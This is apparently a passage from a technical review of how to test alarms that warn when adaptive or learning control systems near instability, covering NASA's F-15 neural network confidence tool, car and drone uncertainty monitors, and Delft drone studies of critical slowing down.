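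The engineer should decide in advance which result would rule the alarm out. Suppose the threshold makes the alarm sound in 5% of familiar runs far from the limit, and the engineer then makes 60 familiar runs close to the limit. An alarm that did not respond to the margin would sound in about three of those runs, and in eight or more only about 1% of the time, so the engineer could reject any alarm that sounds in fewer than eight. Using the same sequence of gusts at every stage makes the comparison more precise, because any difference between two matching runs must come from the change in the plant.

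The engineer needs to check the unfamiliar runs separately, comparing how often the alarm sounds close to the limit and far from it. If it sounds equally often at both distances, it is detecting unfamiliarity. If the alarm passes both checks, the engineer can use the same recordings to compare it with tracking error and autocorrelation. Measuring lead times requires more runs, in which the loop crosses the limit.

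### NASA's confidence tool

The claim that a wide error band means a system is near instability goes back to three simulator runs. Gupta and Schumann's 2004 paper, *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, described a monitor for the learned controller of NASA's modified F-15, which later flew with a network that learned during flight.

The conventional part of this controller combines the pilot's stick commands with readings of airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to work out how the aircraft should move. It then uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which movements of the control surfaces should produce that motion. If a surface breaks, the model is wrong and the aircraft's motion differs from what was intended. The network learns from this difference during flight and adds a correction.

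The confidence tool computes a band around this correction that should contain the true value with 95% probability. It uses a Bayesian estimate based on the network's weights and the data the network has learned from so far. The band therefore measures uncertainty about the correction, and the tool does not calculate a stability margin.

In the first run, the aircraft was undamaged. The pilot gave a command at 1.5 seconds and the network produced a small correction. The band widened while the network adapted, then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface also jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle in each. The corrections and the bands were both much larger. The band was widest in the run that Gupta and Schumann had found to be very close to the stability limit. They took the large waves in the network's output and the very low confidence as "a clear indication" that the limit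 was near.

The aircraft in that run had not yet reached the limit, so the band widened while the loop could still recover. But the damage, the size of the correction and the closeness to the limit all increased together across the three runs, and any of them could have widened the band. With only three runs, a measure unrelated to stability would have a one-in-three chance of being highest in the run nearest the limit. The waves in the output were also visible without the tool. Gupta and Schumann did not compare the band with the tracking error or any measure of oscillation.

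The design of the network suggests another reason why the band might follow the waves. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe it as a Sigma-Pi network, which transforms its inputs with fixed functions, such as squares, multiplies the results together and outputs a weighted sum of the products. This output is linear in the weights, so the g in the Bayesian formula gᵀΣg is the list of products. If the aircraft swings more widely, the products grow, and the band can widen even if the uncertainty in the weights has not changed. In that case, the band would provide much the same information as the size of the swings.

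Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later ran the tool on a real-time F-15 simulator with a cockpit, flying at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow during normal flight. They then simulated a failure of the canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings. Around the same time, the pilot made a series of doublets with the stick, which exposed the failure and made the network adapt, and the band widened substantially. Later doublets still made the network adapt, but the band was much narrower by then, which the team took as a sign that the network was learning to handle the failure.

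This supports using the band to follow the network's learning. It is weaker evidence for using the band as a warning, because the band widened only after the failure. It would also have been hard to tell damage from ordinary adaptation by band width alone, since the band also widened in the undamaged run of 2004. A threshold between the two levels might work, but neither paper proposes one or gives a rate of missed failures or false alarms.

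A band that narrows after a failure does not show that the aircraft has regained its old margin, either. In a separate analysis, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues fitted a simple model to the simulated aircraft's pitch response, first with the aircraft undamaged, then with it damaged and the network fully trained. One fitted number is the damping ratio, which is 0 if swings never die out and 1 or more if there are no swings.

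| Fitted quantity | Undamaged | Damaged, network fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Natural frequency (radians per second) | 2.9 | 2.02 |
| Time delay (seconds) | 0.005 | 0.026 |

By these figures, a pitch disturbance takes about 50% longer to die away in the damaged aircraft. That is still comfortable, although the simple model fitted the damaged aircraft less well. The team did not report the width of the band for this case. A network that had finished learning would normally have a narrow band, so an operator watching only the band would probably not see that the aircraft was recovering more slowly. The same paper warns that longer delays can lead to oscillations that the pilot's own corrections sustain, and that these can become uncontrollable.

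Another of the team's experiments came close to the staged test. They set the canards' gain to a range of incorrect values between −0.5 and 2 and recorded the jump in pitch rate at the moment of failure, with and without the network. The network reduced the jump noticeably at negative gains and hardly changed it at the highest. It made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to later pilot commands. If the team had also calculated the stability margin at each gain and plotted the band against it, they would have tested the 2004 claim directly.

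In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues set out to explain how the tool's output relates to controllability and safety margins, so that the pilot could use it. But the paper with the canard run presents the bands and the handling analysis side by side, with no formula or plot relating the two.

NASA's F-15 programme also used another type of network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, which represents its inputs by a set of reference points and adds more where its errors are large. *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (2006) introduced a validity index for this network, which estimates during flight how trustworthy each output is. The work extended the monitoring to individual weights in both types of network, measuring how strongly each weight affects the output and how well the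 network has determined its value.

The two measures are useful together, because an uncertain weight does little harm if the output barely depends on it. They could help an engineer trace a wide band to the few weights responsible, and from there to the kind of manoeuvre the network has not yet learned. The tests on the F-15 control system concerned the network's performance, so they add no evidence about the link to the stability margin beyond what the confidence tool provided.

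### Predicting a car's path error from known faults

Schubert and colleagues used uncertainty in the other way, as a range around a forecast. Their network predicted how far a car would stray sideways from its planned path during a lane change, given the road, the manoeuvre and any faults in the steering or motors. The car was a simulated research vehicle whose four wheels could steer, drive and brake independently. Its controller repeatedly planned a short way ahead and adjusted all four wheels.

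The 20,000 simulated lane changes covered every combination of 50 stretches of road, 20 manoeuvres and 20 fault conditions, one of which had no fault, at speeds of 30 to 50 kilometres an hour. A fault limited how far or how fast a wheel could steer, or how much torque it could apply. The network was trained on 16,000 of the runs to predict lower and upper bounds for the largest sideways deviation. Another 2,000 runs were used to set the conformal correction to these bounds, and the remaining 2,000 were used for testing.

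| Intended coverage | Measured coverage | Median interval length | Length exceeded by one interval in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.4% | 5.2 cm | 25.3 cm |
| 95% | 93.7% | 5.7 cm | 25.2 cm |
| 99% | 99.1% | 8.2 cm | 42.0 cm |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 9.6 cm | 53.5 cm |

The measured coverage is close to the intended coverage, and the small shortfalls at 90% and 95% could be due to chance. Most intervals are a few centimetres long. The long ones came mainly from runs with large deviations, so the forecast was least precise when the car was controlling its path badly, as an uncertainty alarm would need. But the upper bound already gives the planner this information in metres, which it can compare directly with the room available.

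Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has 41 centimetres of free space on each side and one front wheel that can steer through only 2% of its normal angle. For a lane change with accelerations up to 3 metres per second squared, the upper bound on the car's deviation is 24 centimetres in the 95% forecast, which is acceptable, but 53 centimetres in the 99% forecast, which exceeds the free space. The actual deviation was 19 centimetres. Whether the car could change lanes therefore depended on the choice of coverage, which they leave to whoever sets the acceptable risk.

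Their worked example covers this fault and four others, plus the healthy car, at five acceleration limits. In three of the 30 cases, the car strayed further than the 95% upper bound. That is not many more than expected, but all three involved faulty steering and accelerations of only 1 or 2 metres per second squared. In one, with the nearly fixed front wheel, the bound was 3 centimetres and the car strayed 10 centimetres. In another, the 99% bound (18 centimetres) was lower than the 95% bound (26 centimetres), and the car strayed 27 centimetres. A higher coverage level should never give a lower upper bound, but Schubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each level, and their method doesn't force the bounds to stay in order.

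The study measured path deviation, but a car can stray 50 centimetres while its control loop remains stable. The simulation left out sensor noise and delay, so it excluded one of the most common causes of instability. The network also received the faults as inputs. In a real car, a separate system would have to identify them first, and if it missed one, the network would produce the same forecast and interval as for a healthy car.

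### Cars that leave the road and drones that approach obstacles

The largest simulated tests of uncertainty as a warning come from self-driving research, where failure usually means leaving the road or hitting something. Grewal and colleagues defined failure as leaving the road. The results for their ensemble of five networks differ by cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | Failures flagged 1, 2 and 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were correct |
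|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 42%, 43% |
| Moderate rain, fog or snow | 100%, 97%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 72% |
| Impaired steering network, sunny weather | 100%, 96%, 81% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The failures in bad weather involved both danger and unfamiliar images, so they cannot show which set off the alarm. The runs with impaired networks are more informative because the weather and the track were familiar. They come closest to the familiar but dangerous runs that a stability test needs.

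Grewal and colleagues compared the ensemble with SelfOracle, a monitor that measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, which it does poorly when they are unlike its training data. Of the failures caused by impaired networks, SelfOracle flagged 82% one second ahead and 41% three seconds ahead, while the ensemble flagged 100% and 81%. The ensemble's disagreement therefore contained information that SelfOracle's measure did not capture. In extreme weather, SelfOracle did better on false alarms, with about 72% of its alarms correct.

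Grewal and colleagues computed the ensemble's uncertainty from recordings of earlier runs, using networks they had trained themselves rather than the network that was driving. In the runs with impaired networks, sound networks were therefore processing images from a car that a faulty one was steering. Their disagreement may have risen because the car had already drifted to an odd position on the road. This would still be a useful warning, since three seconds is about 40 metres at the simulator's 30 miles an hour. But it would signal a failure already in progress, which simply measuring the car's distance from the lane centre might also have caught. The study did not compare the two methods.

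It is also hard to tell how often the alarm would sound in bad weather that the car handled safely. Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms in normal, sunny runs, but in discussing the results they attribute the lower share of correct alarms to measuring that share in abnormal conditions. Safe driving in unfamiliar conditions is most likely to cause false alarms, so its false alarm rate should be reported separately.

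The same simulator could test a warning of instability. An engineer could keep the sunny weather and delay the steering commands by increasing amounts until the car began to weave. While the weaving was small, the images would still resemble the ensemble's training data. The test would show whether the ensemble's disagreement rose before the car reached the edge of the lane.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated drones navigating between two box-shaped obstacles. Uncertainty here means erratic commands, such as a drone repeatedly turning back and forth in front of a gap, rather than the variance of a network's output. The monitor is an autoencoder that reconstructs 25 heading commands from the past five seconds. It was trained on flights that stayed well away from obstacles, and it raises an alarm when it reconstructs the commands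 poorly over four overlapping windows.

Three of the researchers labelled the flights by looking at plots of the drone's path. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. The table compares the monitor's alarms with these labels for two sets of flights, one with varied obstacle layouts and another from an earlier search for dangerous ones.

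| Flights | Unsafe flights with an alarm | Safe flights with an alarm | Average time from alarm to within 1 m of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts (189) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 164 (10%) | 50 s |
| Dangerous layouts (542) | 120 of 138 (87%) | 42 of 404 (10%) | 42 s |

Most of the monitor's errors occurred because erratic commands were only weakly linked to danger. The monitor caught 84% of the flights that the researchers had labelled erratic in the varied set and 93% in the other. But the researchers had labelled nine of the 25 unsafe flights in the varied set as steady, because the drone flew into danger without wavering, and half of the erratic flights in that set ended safely. Even a perfect detector of erratic commands would have missed 36% of the unsafe flights there, and half of its alarms would have been false.

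These percentages are also less certain than they would be with 189 independent flights, because the flights used only 21 obstacle layouts, with nine runs of each. The same people judged both hesitation and danger from the same plots, so a messy path near an obstacle may have influenced both labels.

The lead times were long because of the way the drones failed. In one flight, the alarm sounded about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone then hovered and turned in search of a route until it entered the unsafe area at about 300 seconds. The drones were on average about 3.5 metres from an obstacle when the alarm sounded. Drones in easy layouts normally stayed farther away than that, so an alarm based on distance alone might have worked about as well, but Khatiri and colleagues do not report trying one.

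The monitor would be far too slow to warn of an unstable attitude loop. Its four windows span 12.5 seconds, whereas the drones in the 2026 study of critical slowing down gave less than a second of warning. Khatiri and colleagues simulated flights without wind. A drone can also hesitate between two routes while its attitude loop stays stable.

Later work on robots and cars has focused on the difference between unfamiliarity and failure. Römer and colleagues required two warnings together because unfamiliar images do not always lead to failure, and because uncertainty can rise temporarily in successful runs. In their tests, failure meant that a robot did not complete its task. They set their thresholds without any failed runs, which are hard to collect on real robots. An engineer testing an instability alarm can produce as many failed runs as needed in a simulator.

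*Centaur* (2025) compared several measures of uncertainty on a driving network that scores candidate paths for the car. The best measure, entropy computed over groups of paths, identified 62.8% of the moments when the network's chosen path would fail. A path failed if it scored poorly on a driving benchmark that checks, among other things, whether the car stays on the drivable area and keeps enough time to avoid a collision. In one published example, the network was confident in a path that failed, an error that no threshold on uncertainty can catch.

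## Testing on flight data

Flight recordings contain real delays, vibrations and sensor faults, whereas a simulator contains only those its builders put in. However, the recordings include few losses of control, and the stability margin is rarely known. It is also easy to give the monitor, by mistake, information during testing that it would not have had in flight.

### Preparing the recordings

The engineer first decides when each flight lost control, using a rule fixed before looking at the alarm's output. The choice of rule affects the measured lead time. If a drone's swings double every 0.3 seconds, for example, defining loss of control as 45 degrees of tilt instead of 90 shortens every lead time by 0.3 seconds, which is most of a 0.44-second warning.

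It is safer to mark the start of the dangerous manoeuvre, the point where the swings begin to grow, and the loss of control. An alarm before the manoeuvre is false, and one after the swings begin to grow is late.

Some flights fit neither group. In the recordings used for the 2026 drone study, some spinning drones crashed in the confined flight arena before tilting past 90 degrees. Van Beers and colleagues left these flights out of the ordinary group, where any alarm would have counted as false. An engineer who excludes flights this way should report how many were excluded.

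The engineer next divides the recordings into one set for tuning the alarm and another for testing it, keeping each flight whole. At 500 readings a second, successive windows of 300 readings share 299. If the engineer split the readings at random, nearly identical windows would end up in both sets, and a monitor that had only memorised the tuning data would score well. Flights with the same damaged propeller on the same day also resemble each other, so a stricter test keeps them in the same set. To support a claim that the alarm works on other drones, the engineer has to leave whole drones out of the tuning set. The healthy baseline, the smoothing windows and the threshold must all come from the tuning flights.

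The ordinary flights should include hard manoeuvres, because otherwise any measure of violent motion would appear to warn of instability. On the 265-gram drone in the 2026 study, the alarm sounded on average before roll or pitch passed 40 degrees. The same drone routinely passed 70 degrees in ordinary flights, so a limit on tilt could not have warned as early without many false alarms. The ordinary flights also included accelerations of up to 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity.

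However, they did not include the fast spin that preceded the losses of control, so a detector that recognised only the spin could have scored well on these recordings. The test lacked a comparison case in which the drone spun slowly enough to withstand it without losing control.

The engineer then replays each recording through the monitor one reading at a time. Processing the signals can accidentally give the monitor future data. A moving average centred on the current reading uses later readings, as does a filter run forwards and then backwards over the recording. Dividing a signal by its largest value in the flight is worse, because that value may come from the crash itself. To check for future data, the engineer can cut the recording off at some moment and run the monitor again. The output up to that moment should not change. The engineer should also add the time the monitor needs to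 compute each result to the time recorded for that result.

If the network learns during flight, the replay must use the weights the network had at each moment, so the flight computer must record them.

### The F-15 with reduced stability

NASA's F-15 flights came close to the staged test that the simulator work lacked. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes how the team made the aircraft less stable by known amounts. The F-15's canards normally move in response to the angle of attack, which keeps the aircraft from being unstable in pitch. The team multiplied this response by a number they could change in flight. A value of 1 left the response unchanged, and negative values moved the canards in the opposite direction.

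At each setting, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. Bosworth calculated the stability margins from the recordings and a model of the flight controls. The failure weakened the control loop, so the danger was too little gain instead of too much. The table therefore gives the fall in gain that would have made the aircraft unstable, converted from Bosworth's figures in decibels.

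| Canard multiplier | Destabilising fall in gain, no network | Destabilising fall in gain, with network | Phase margin, no network | Phase margin, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

The network restored most of the lost margin and made the aircraft more tolerant of weak controls at every setting. The improvement in phase margin is smaller when expressed as time, because the network also made the loop respond faster. At −1.5, the extra delay the loop could tolerate rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, but at −1.0, where the failure was mild, it fell from about 0.24 to 0.20 seconds.

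The network's weights also kept changing after the larger failures, although the team had hoped they would settle after a series of standard manoeuvres. Bosworth used the average weights during each stick test to calculate the margins in the table. When the pilot repeated the test at −1.5, the weights moved further and one reached its permitted limit. The aircraft then followed its intended response more closely, but the higher gain reduced the margin at high frequencies. A resonant peak began to appear at about 15 radians per second, or 2.4 cycles a second.

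This happened because the network learned from the tracking error, and nothing in the system measured the stability margin. Bosworth notes that the network would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun. He suggests measuring the margin in flight and using it in the learning rule.

The second stick test is a difficult case for an uncertainty alarm. A Bayesian estimate with a fixed noise level narrows as data accumulate, so the uncertainty band would normally have been narrower after the second test than after the first, even though the high-frequency margin was smaller by then.

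### The frozen stabilator

The team's other simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report how two pilots rated the handling when they flew in formation with this failure. The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

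In one case the network clearly helped. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and one pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish. The network also reduced unwanted roll by about 30% near that frequency.

The other pilot's corrections sustained a roll oscillation with two of the three frozen positions. He rated fine sideways control at 7 in both, whereas he had rated it at 4 and 3 without the network.

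Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to one weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch commands. In their model of the aircraft, setting this weight to zero restored a normal roll response. Strengthening another weight did too, and the network could have done this in flight, but it did not because the designers had set it to ignore small errors. They had set the cut-off at 120% of the errors recorded during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The errors during the roll oscillation stayed below the cut-off, so the network did not adapt to them. An uncertainty estimate updated from the same filtered errors would also have missed the oscillation.

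Instability is harder to label in these results because the pilot, like the network, was adapting within the closed loop. On his first flight with the stabilator frozen and no network, one pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5. On a later flight with the same failure, he gave two 3s because he had learned how to fly with it.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues add results from a harder task, keeping a gunsight on a turning aircraft. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, turning the network on improved one pilot's rating for large corrections from 5 to 3, but worsened the other pilot's rating for pitch oscillation from 2 to 5, where 1 means no oscillation. With the canard multiplier at −0.5, by contrast, the network removed the oscillation that the first pilot had noticed in formation flight. These results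 show that a network of this kind can cause oscillations, but two pilots flying a few tasks each are too small a sample to show how often it does.

### Uncertainty measures on the F-15

The programme's earlier flights, in 2003, did use uncertainty. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes software that estimated in flight how strongly the aircraft's forces and turning moments depended on its angle of attack and control surfaces. Some estimates were poor, so the software checked each one's variance, persistence and the amount of information behind it. A neural network learned only from the estimates that passed. In one 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the first usable estimate of the stabilator's effect on pitch arrived after about four seconds.

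These tests screened the data for the learning network. They were not used as an alarm, and the flight controls did not use the network's output. Estimates can fail such tests when the aircraft is flying steadily, because its motion then contains little information. An alarm based on the same variances would have to distinguish steady flight from danger.

Comparison with flight data can expose errors that come from a network's training data. An older network in the programme supplied the flight controls with a description of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Its designers had trained it on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. In flight, the new software's estimate of the effect of angle of attack on pitch differed from the older network's value by more than 50%. The members of an ensemble trained on the same data would probably have agreed on the wrong value.

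When the learning network began to influence the controls in 2006, the team added a safety monitor that checked the size and speed of the network's commands. Bomben and colleagues describe a moving window around the command, which let the network make small changes quickly and large changes slowly. If a command moved too fast, the monitor limited its speed. The research system switched off if the command kept pressing against the window, and switched off at once if a command passed a fixed outer limit. Such a monitor would catch a sudden faulty command, but it does not measure how uncertain the network is.

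Neither Bosworth nor Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report any measure of the network's uncertainty, whether computed in flight or from the recordings. Their results do not include NASA's confidence tool.

The recordings would suit such a test because they include the network's weights over time, and the flights with reduced stability have measured margins at four settings with the network on. An engineer could run the confidence tool on them and compare the width of its band with the margins. The comparison should use the same part of the same manoeuvre at each setting, because larger stick movements can widen the band by themselves. Four settings would be too few to establish an alarm threshold, but they could show whether the band narrowed as the margin shrank.

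### Damaged propellers and autocorrelation

The strongest alternative to network uncertainty is critical slowing down, which needs no neural network. Most of the evidence from real flights comes from two studies at Delft University of Technology.

In the 2025 study, van Beers and colleagues made 247 flights of about a minute each with the heavier of their two drones. The propellers were undamaged in 50 flights. One propeller was missing 10% of its blade tips in 105 flights and 15% in the other 92. The drone hovered, flew circles or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in wind from a large fan.

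The researchers recorded the speed of each rotor, removed slow changes, and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. They then took the median for each rotor in each flight. The probability that a median from a flight with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63), where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80).

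The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors of one drone as independent even though they share the same gusts and controller. In the worst case, where the four medians carry no more information than one, the intervals would be about twice as wide, roughly 0.50 to 0.68 and 0.68 to 0.84. The result at 15% would still hold, but the one at 10% would be borderline.

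A probability of 0.76 is also a weak basis for an alarm. If the medians followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that 5% of undamaged flights exceeded would catch only about 26% of flights with 15% damage and 9% of those with 10% damage. The damaged flights varied more than the undamaged ones, which could raise these figures. Averaging over four flights with the same damage would raise the 26% to about 64%, if the flights were independent. The measure therefore looks better suited to deciding when a drone needs inspection than to sounding an alarm in a single flight.

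Combining all four rotors probably diluted the signal, since only one propeller was damaged. Van Beers and colleagues found that most of the rise in their example flights came from the damaged rotor. At 15% damage, the three undamaged rotors must also have changed, as expected if the damage affected the whole closed loop. If those three had stayed at 0.5, the overall probability could not have exceeded about (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 0.63.

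Blade damage also adds vibration, which could change the autocorrelation without any loss of stability. The lighter drone's 120 hovering flights, with up to 55% damage, are some evidence against this explanation. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage, but at higher damage levels than on the heavier drone, which matches the lighter drone's greater tolerance of damage.

The study cannot be used to calculate a lead time or a miss rate, because none of its 247 flights crashed. At 15% damage, some tasks caused so many flyaways that the team completed fewer flights than planned. Leaving out the failed attempts may have made the signal look weaker than it was. Van Beers and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation after the flights, although they chose methods that could run on board.

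However, the autocorrelation rose while the drone could still fly, at fixed levels of damage, as a precursor should. Recordings of crashes lack this evidence.

### A forecast from critical slowing down

The 2026 study used recordings of flights that did end in loss of control. To make a forecast from the autocorrelation, van Beers and colleagues first calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of each of the rotor-speed differences for roll, pitch and yaw over the latest 50 readings, or 0.1 seconds.

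For each signal, the method takes the median of the recent autocorrelation values that are not negative as a first estimate, P, of the probability that the drone is losing control. To reduce false alarms, it also compares the recent values with two reference sets, one from ordinary flights and one that represents loss of control. The distance to each set is the average amount the values would have to shift to match it.

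If the distance to the ordinary set is d_N and the distance to the loss-of-control set is d_L, the corrected probability is

P × d_N / (P × d_N + (1 − P) × d_L).

If the median is 0.9, d_N is 0.35 and d_L is 0.05, the corrected probability is 0.98. If another drone has a median of 0.8 but its ordinary values are nearly as high, d_N might be 0.05 and d_L 0.15, which gives a corrected probability of only 0.57. The method averages the results for the three signals and registers a detection when the average reaches 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the drone.

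The forecast comes from running this detector over windows of different lengths. As a drone loses stability, high autocorrelation values fill a short window before they fill a long one. The longest window is meant to detect the loss of stability when it happens, so detections from the shorter windows can be used to predict that moment.

The paper's example uses windows of 300, 500 and 750 readings, at 500 readings a second. If the shortest window gives a detection at reading 1,000 and the trend continues steadily, the middle window should give one at reading 1,200 and the longest at reading 1,450. If the middle window instead gives one at reading 1,100, the drone is deteriorating faster than expected.

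At that point, the shortest window's forecast has 350 readings left. The method halves this to 175, because the middle window took half the expected time. The middle window's own forecast is 750 − 500, or 250 readings. The final forecast counts the middle window twice:

(175 + 2 × 250)/3 = 225 readings, or 0.45 seconds.

The paper's formula limits a forecast to the difference between the two longest windows. With the settings used on the two main test drones, that limit is 0.5 seconds, although the paper's abstract mentions forecasts of up to 0.9 seconds. The average forecast on the smaller drone was about 0.44 seconds, so most of its forecasts must have been close to the limit. The method is therefore better at detecting that control will soon be lost than at predicting exactly when.

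The method does not need recordings of crashes. Van Beers and colleagues also tried a version in which the loss-of-control set was an even spread of values between 0.9 and 1, as the theory suggests. On the 265-gram drone, this version detected the same losses of control as the one based on real data, but slightly later.

### Results against recurrent networks

An earlier Delft study had trained four types of recurrent network to predict loss of control on the smaller, 56-gram drone. Van Beers and colleagues compared these networks with the new forecaster on 49 flights that ended in loss of control and six that did not.

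| Method | Alarm after the spin began and before loss of control (of 49) | Alarm before the spin began (of 49) | Ordinary flights with an alarm (of 6) | Average forecast error, with standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM network | 40 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 (0.71) |
| LSTM network | 41 | 8 | 6 | 0.35 (0.65) |
| CNN-LSTM network | 43 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 (0.83) |
| GRU network | 17 | 32 | 2 | 0.13 (0.50) |
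| Critical slowing down | 48 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 (0.52) |

No method missed a loss of control entirely. Van Beers and colleagues had picked the best of several training runs for each type of network, so the networks were not at an obvious disadvantage.

The new forecaster's advantage over the CNN-LSTM network is less certain than it appears in the table. The forecaster warned too early in one of the 49 flights, and the CNN-LSTM network in six. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much by chance about 6% of the time if the forecaster's one flight is among the network's six, and about 13% of the time if it is not. The advantage over the GRU network is clear.

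The study included three more drones, for a total of 91 losses of control. Two of these drones had flyaways instead of the spin. The 480-gram drone had a resonance in its frame that disrupted the controller during outdoor flights. The 510-gram drone lost control indoors when wind from a fan combined with vibration in its sensors.

| Drone and type of failure | Losses of control | Losses detected | Ordinary flights | Ordinary flights with an alarm |
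|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 g, fast spin | 49 | 49, one of them before the spin | 6 | 1 |
| 265 g, fast spin | 34 | 34 | 11 | 2 |
| 480 g, flyaway | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 510 g, flyaway | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The flyaways involved no fast spin, so it is unlikely that the forecaster was simply detecting spin. Van Beers and colleagues kept the detection windows, thresholds and assumed loss-of-control set from the 265-gram drone, but used each drone's own ordinary flights as its baseline. They also changed the smoothing and autocorrelation windows for the 510-gram drone because its software filtered the signals differently.

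Altogether, the alarm sounded in five of the 31 ordinary flights, or 16%. The one alarm on the 480-gram drone sounded during strong oscillations in rotor speed, which often led to flyaways on that drone, but not during a climb at 11 times gravity. An engineer might call it a correct warning of an instability that did not develop further, but under the study's labels it is a false alarm.

The forecasts of the remaining time transferred less well than the detections. On the 480-gram drone, the average error was −3.1 seconds. The negative sign must mean that the drone stayed under control longer than predicted, because a forecast of about half a second cannot be three seconds too long. On the 265-gram drone, the average error was +0.2 seconds, so control ended sooner than predicted. If no forecast exceeded 0.5 seconds, the actual time left averaged no more than 0.3 seconds. Van Beers and colleagues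 acknowledge that an engineer has to know roughly how quickly a failure develops to choose the windows.

The researchers chose the settings for the two main drones by trying a range of values, and they do not describe setting aside separate flights for testing. The detection rates for those drones may therefore be somewhat too high.

### What small samples allow

An alarm that detects every loss of control in a small test may still miss one later. If the true miss rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of no misses in n flights with a loss of control is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

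For 34 detections in 34 losses, that rate is 8.4%. For either of the larger drones, with four flyaways each, it is 53%. Pooling all 91 losses gives 3.2%, but this assumes that the rate is the same for all four drones and both types of failure.

The false-alarm rates are much less certain because there were so few ordinary flights. The 56-gram drone had one alarm in six ordinary flights, so its true rate could be as high as 58%. Even with no alarms in those six flights, the true rate could have been as high as 39%. Two alarms in 11 flights is consistent with a rate of up to 47%, and one in 13 with a rate of up to 32%.

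An engineer would need 59 ordinary flights in a row without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such flights set one off. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299. Ordinary flights are safe and cheap compared with crashes, so the evidence on false alarms would be the easiest to improve.

### Comparing the two signals on the same flights

Neither Delft study calculates a network's uncertainty. The recurrent networks in the 2026 comparison predicted loss of control directly. The F-15 reports do not compare network uncertainty with autocorrelation either. These sources therefore provide no direct evidence on whether network uncertainty would have warned earlier than autocorrelation or given fewer false alarms.

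The existing drone recordings would allow a first comparison. An engineer could train five networks on some of the ordinary, undamaged flights to predict the drone's rotation from its recent motion and rotor speeds, then replay the recordings and log the networks' disagreement and prediction errors. The autocorrelation alarm would use the same tuning flights. With both alarms set to the same false-alarm rate, the engineer would compare what each detects and how early.

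The spinning flights alone would not show whether disagreement between the networks warns of instability. A spin of 2,000 degrees per second is far outside ordinary flight, so the networks would probably disagree as soon as it began, whether or not the drone was unstable. The test also needs slower spins that the drone can withstand, and flights in which the drone comes close to instability while making familiar movements.

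The flights with damaged propellers come closest to that second kind. The engineer could calculate how often the networks' disagreement was higher with 15% damage than without damage, comparing flights with the same task and wind. The engineer could then compare this score with autocorrelation's 0.76, which should be recalculated on the same flights. If disagreement scored close to 0.5, it would not be detecting the damage. If it scored higher than autocorrelation, the engineer would still have to check whether it was responding to vibration alone, for example by adding harmless vibration to the sensor readings of undamaged flights.

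Comparing detections would also require more losses of control than either main drone provided. Suppose the two alarms disagree on a fifth of the losses, and one of them is right in four out of five of those cases. With 50 losses, they would disagree on ten, and a split of 8 to 2 or wider would occur by chance 11% of the time. With 100 losses, they would disagree on 20, and a split of 16 to 4 or wider would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

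## Testing on data from power, combustion and nuclear plants

Operators work to keep plants away from instability, so even months of sensor records contain few of the events that a test needs. Engineers have instead provoked instability on purpose, measured how fast an artificial disturbance dies away, or simulated the plant. The studies below use uncertainty to indicate how reliable a network's prediction is. None uses it as the warning of instability itself, but some of their results show how uncertainty behaves near the stability limit.

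### Long records and missing events

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms over a long record. A year contains about 3.15 million ten-second windows, so if one ordinary window in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, there will be about 315 false alarms.

Operators' actions also affect the records. Suppose an alarm sounds, an operator lowers the power 20 seconds later, and no instability follows. A simple count scores the alarm as false, although the operator may have prevented an instability. The plant's most dangerous moments may therefore be labelled as normal operation. A fairer test separates out every alarm that came shortly before an intervention and reports how many there were.

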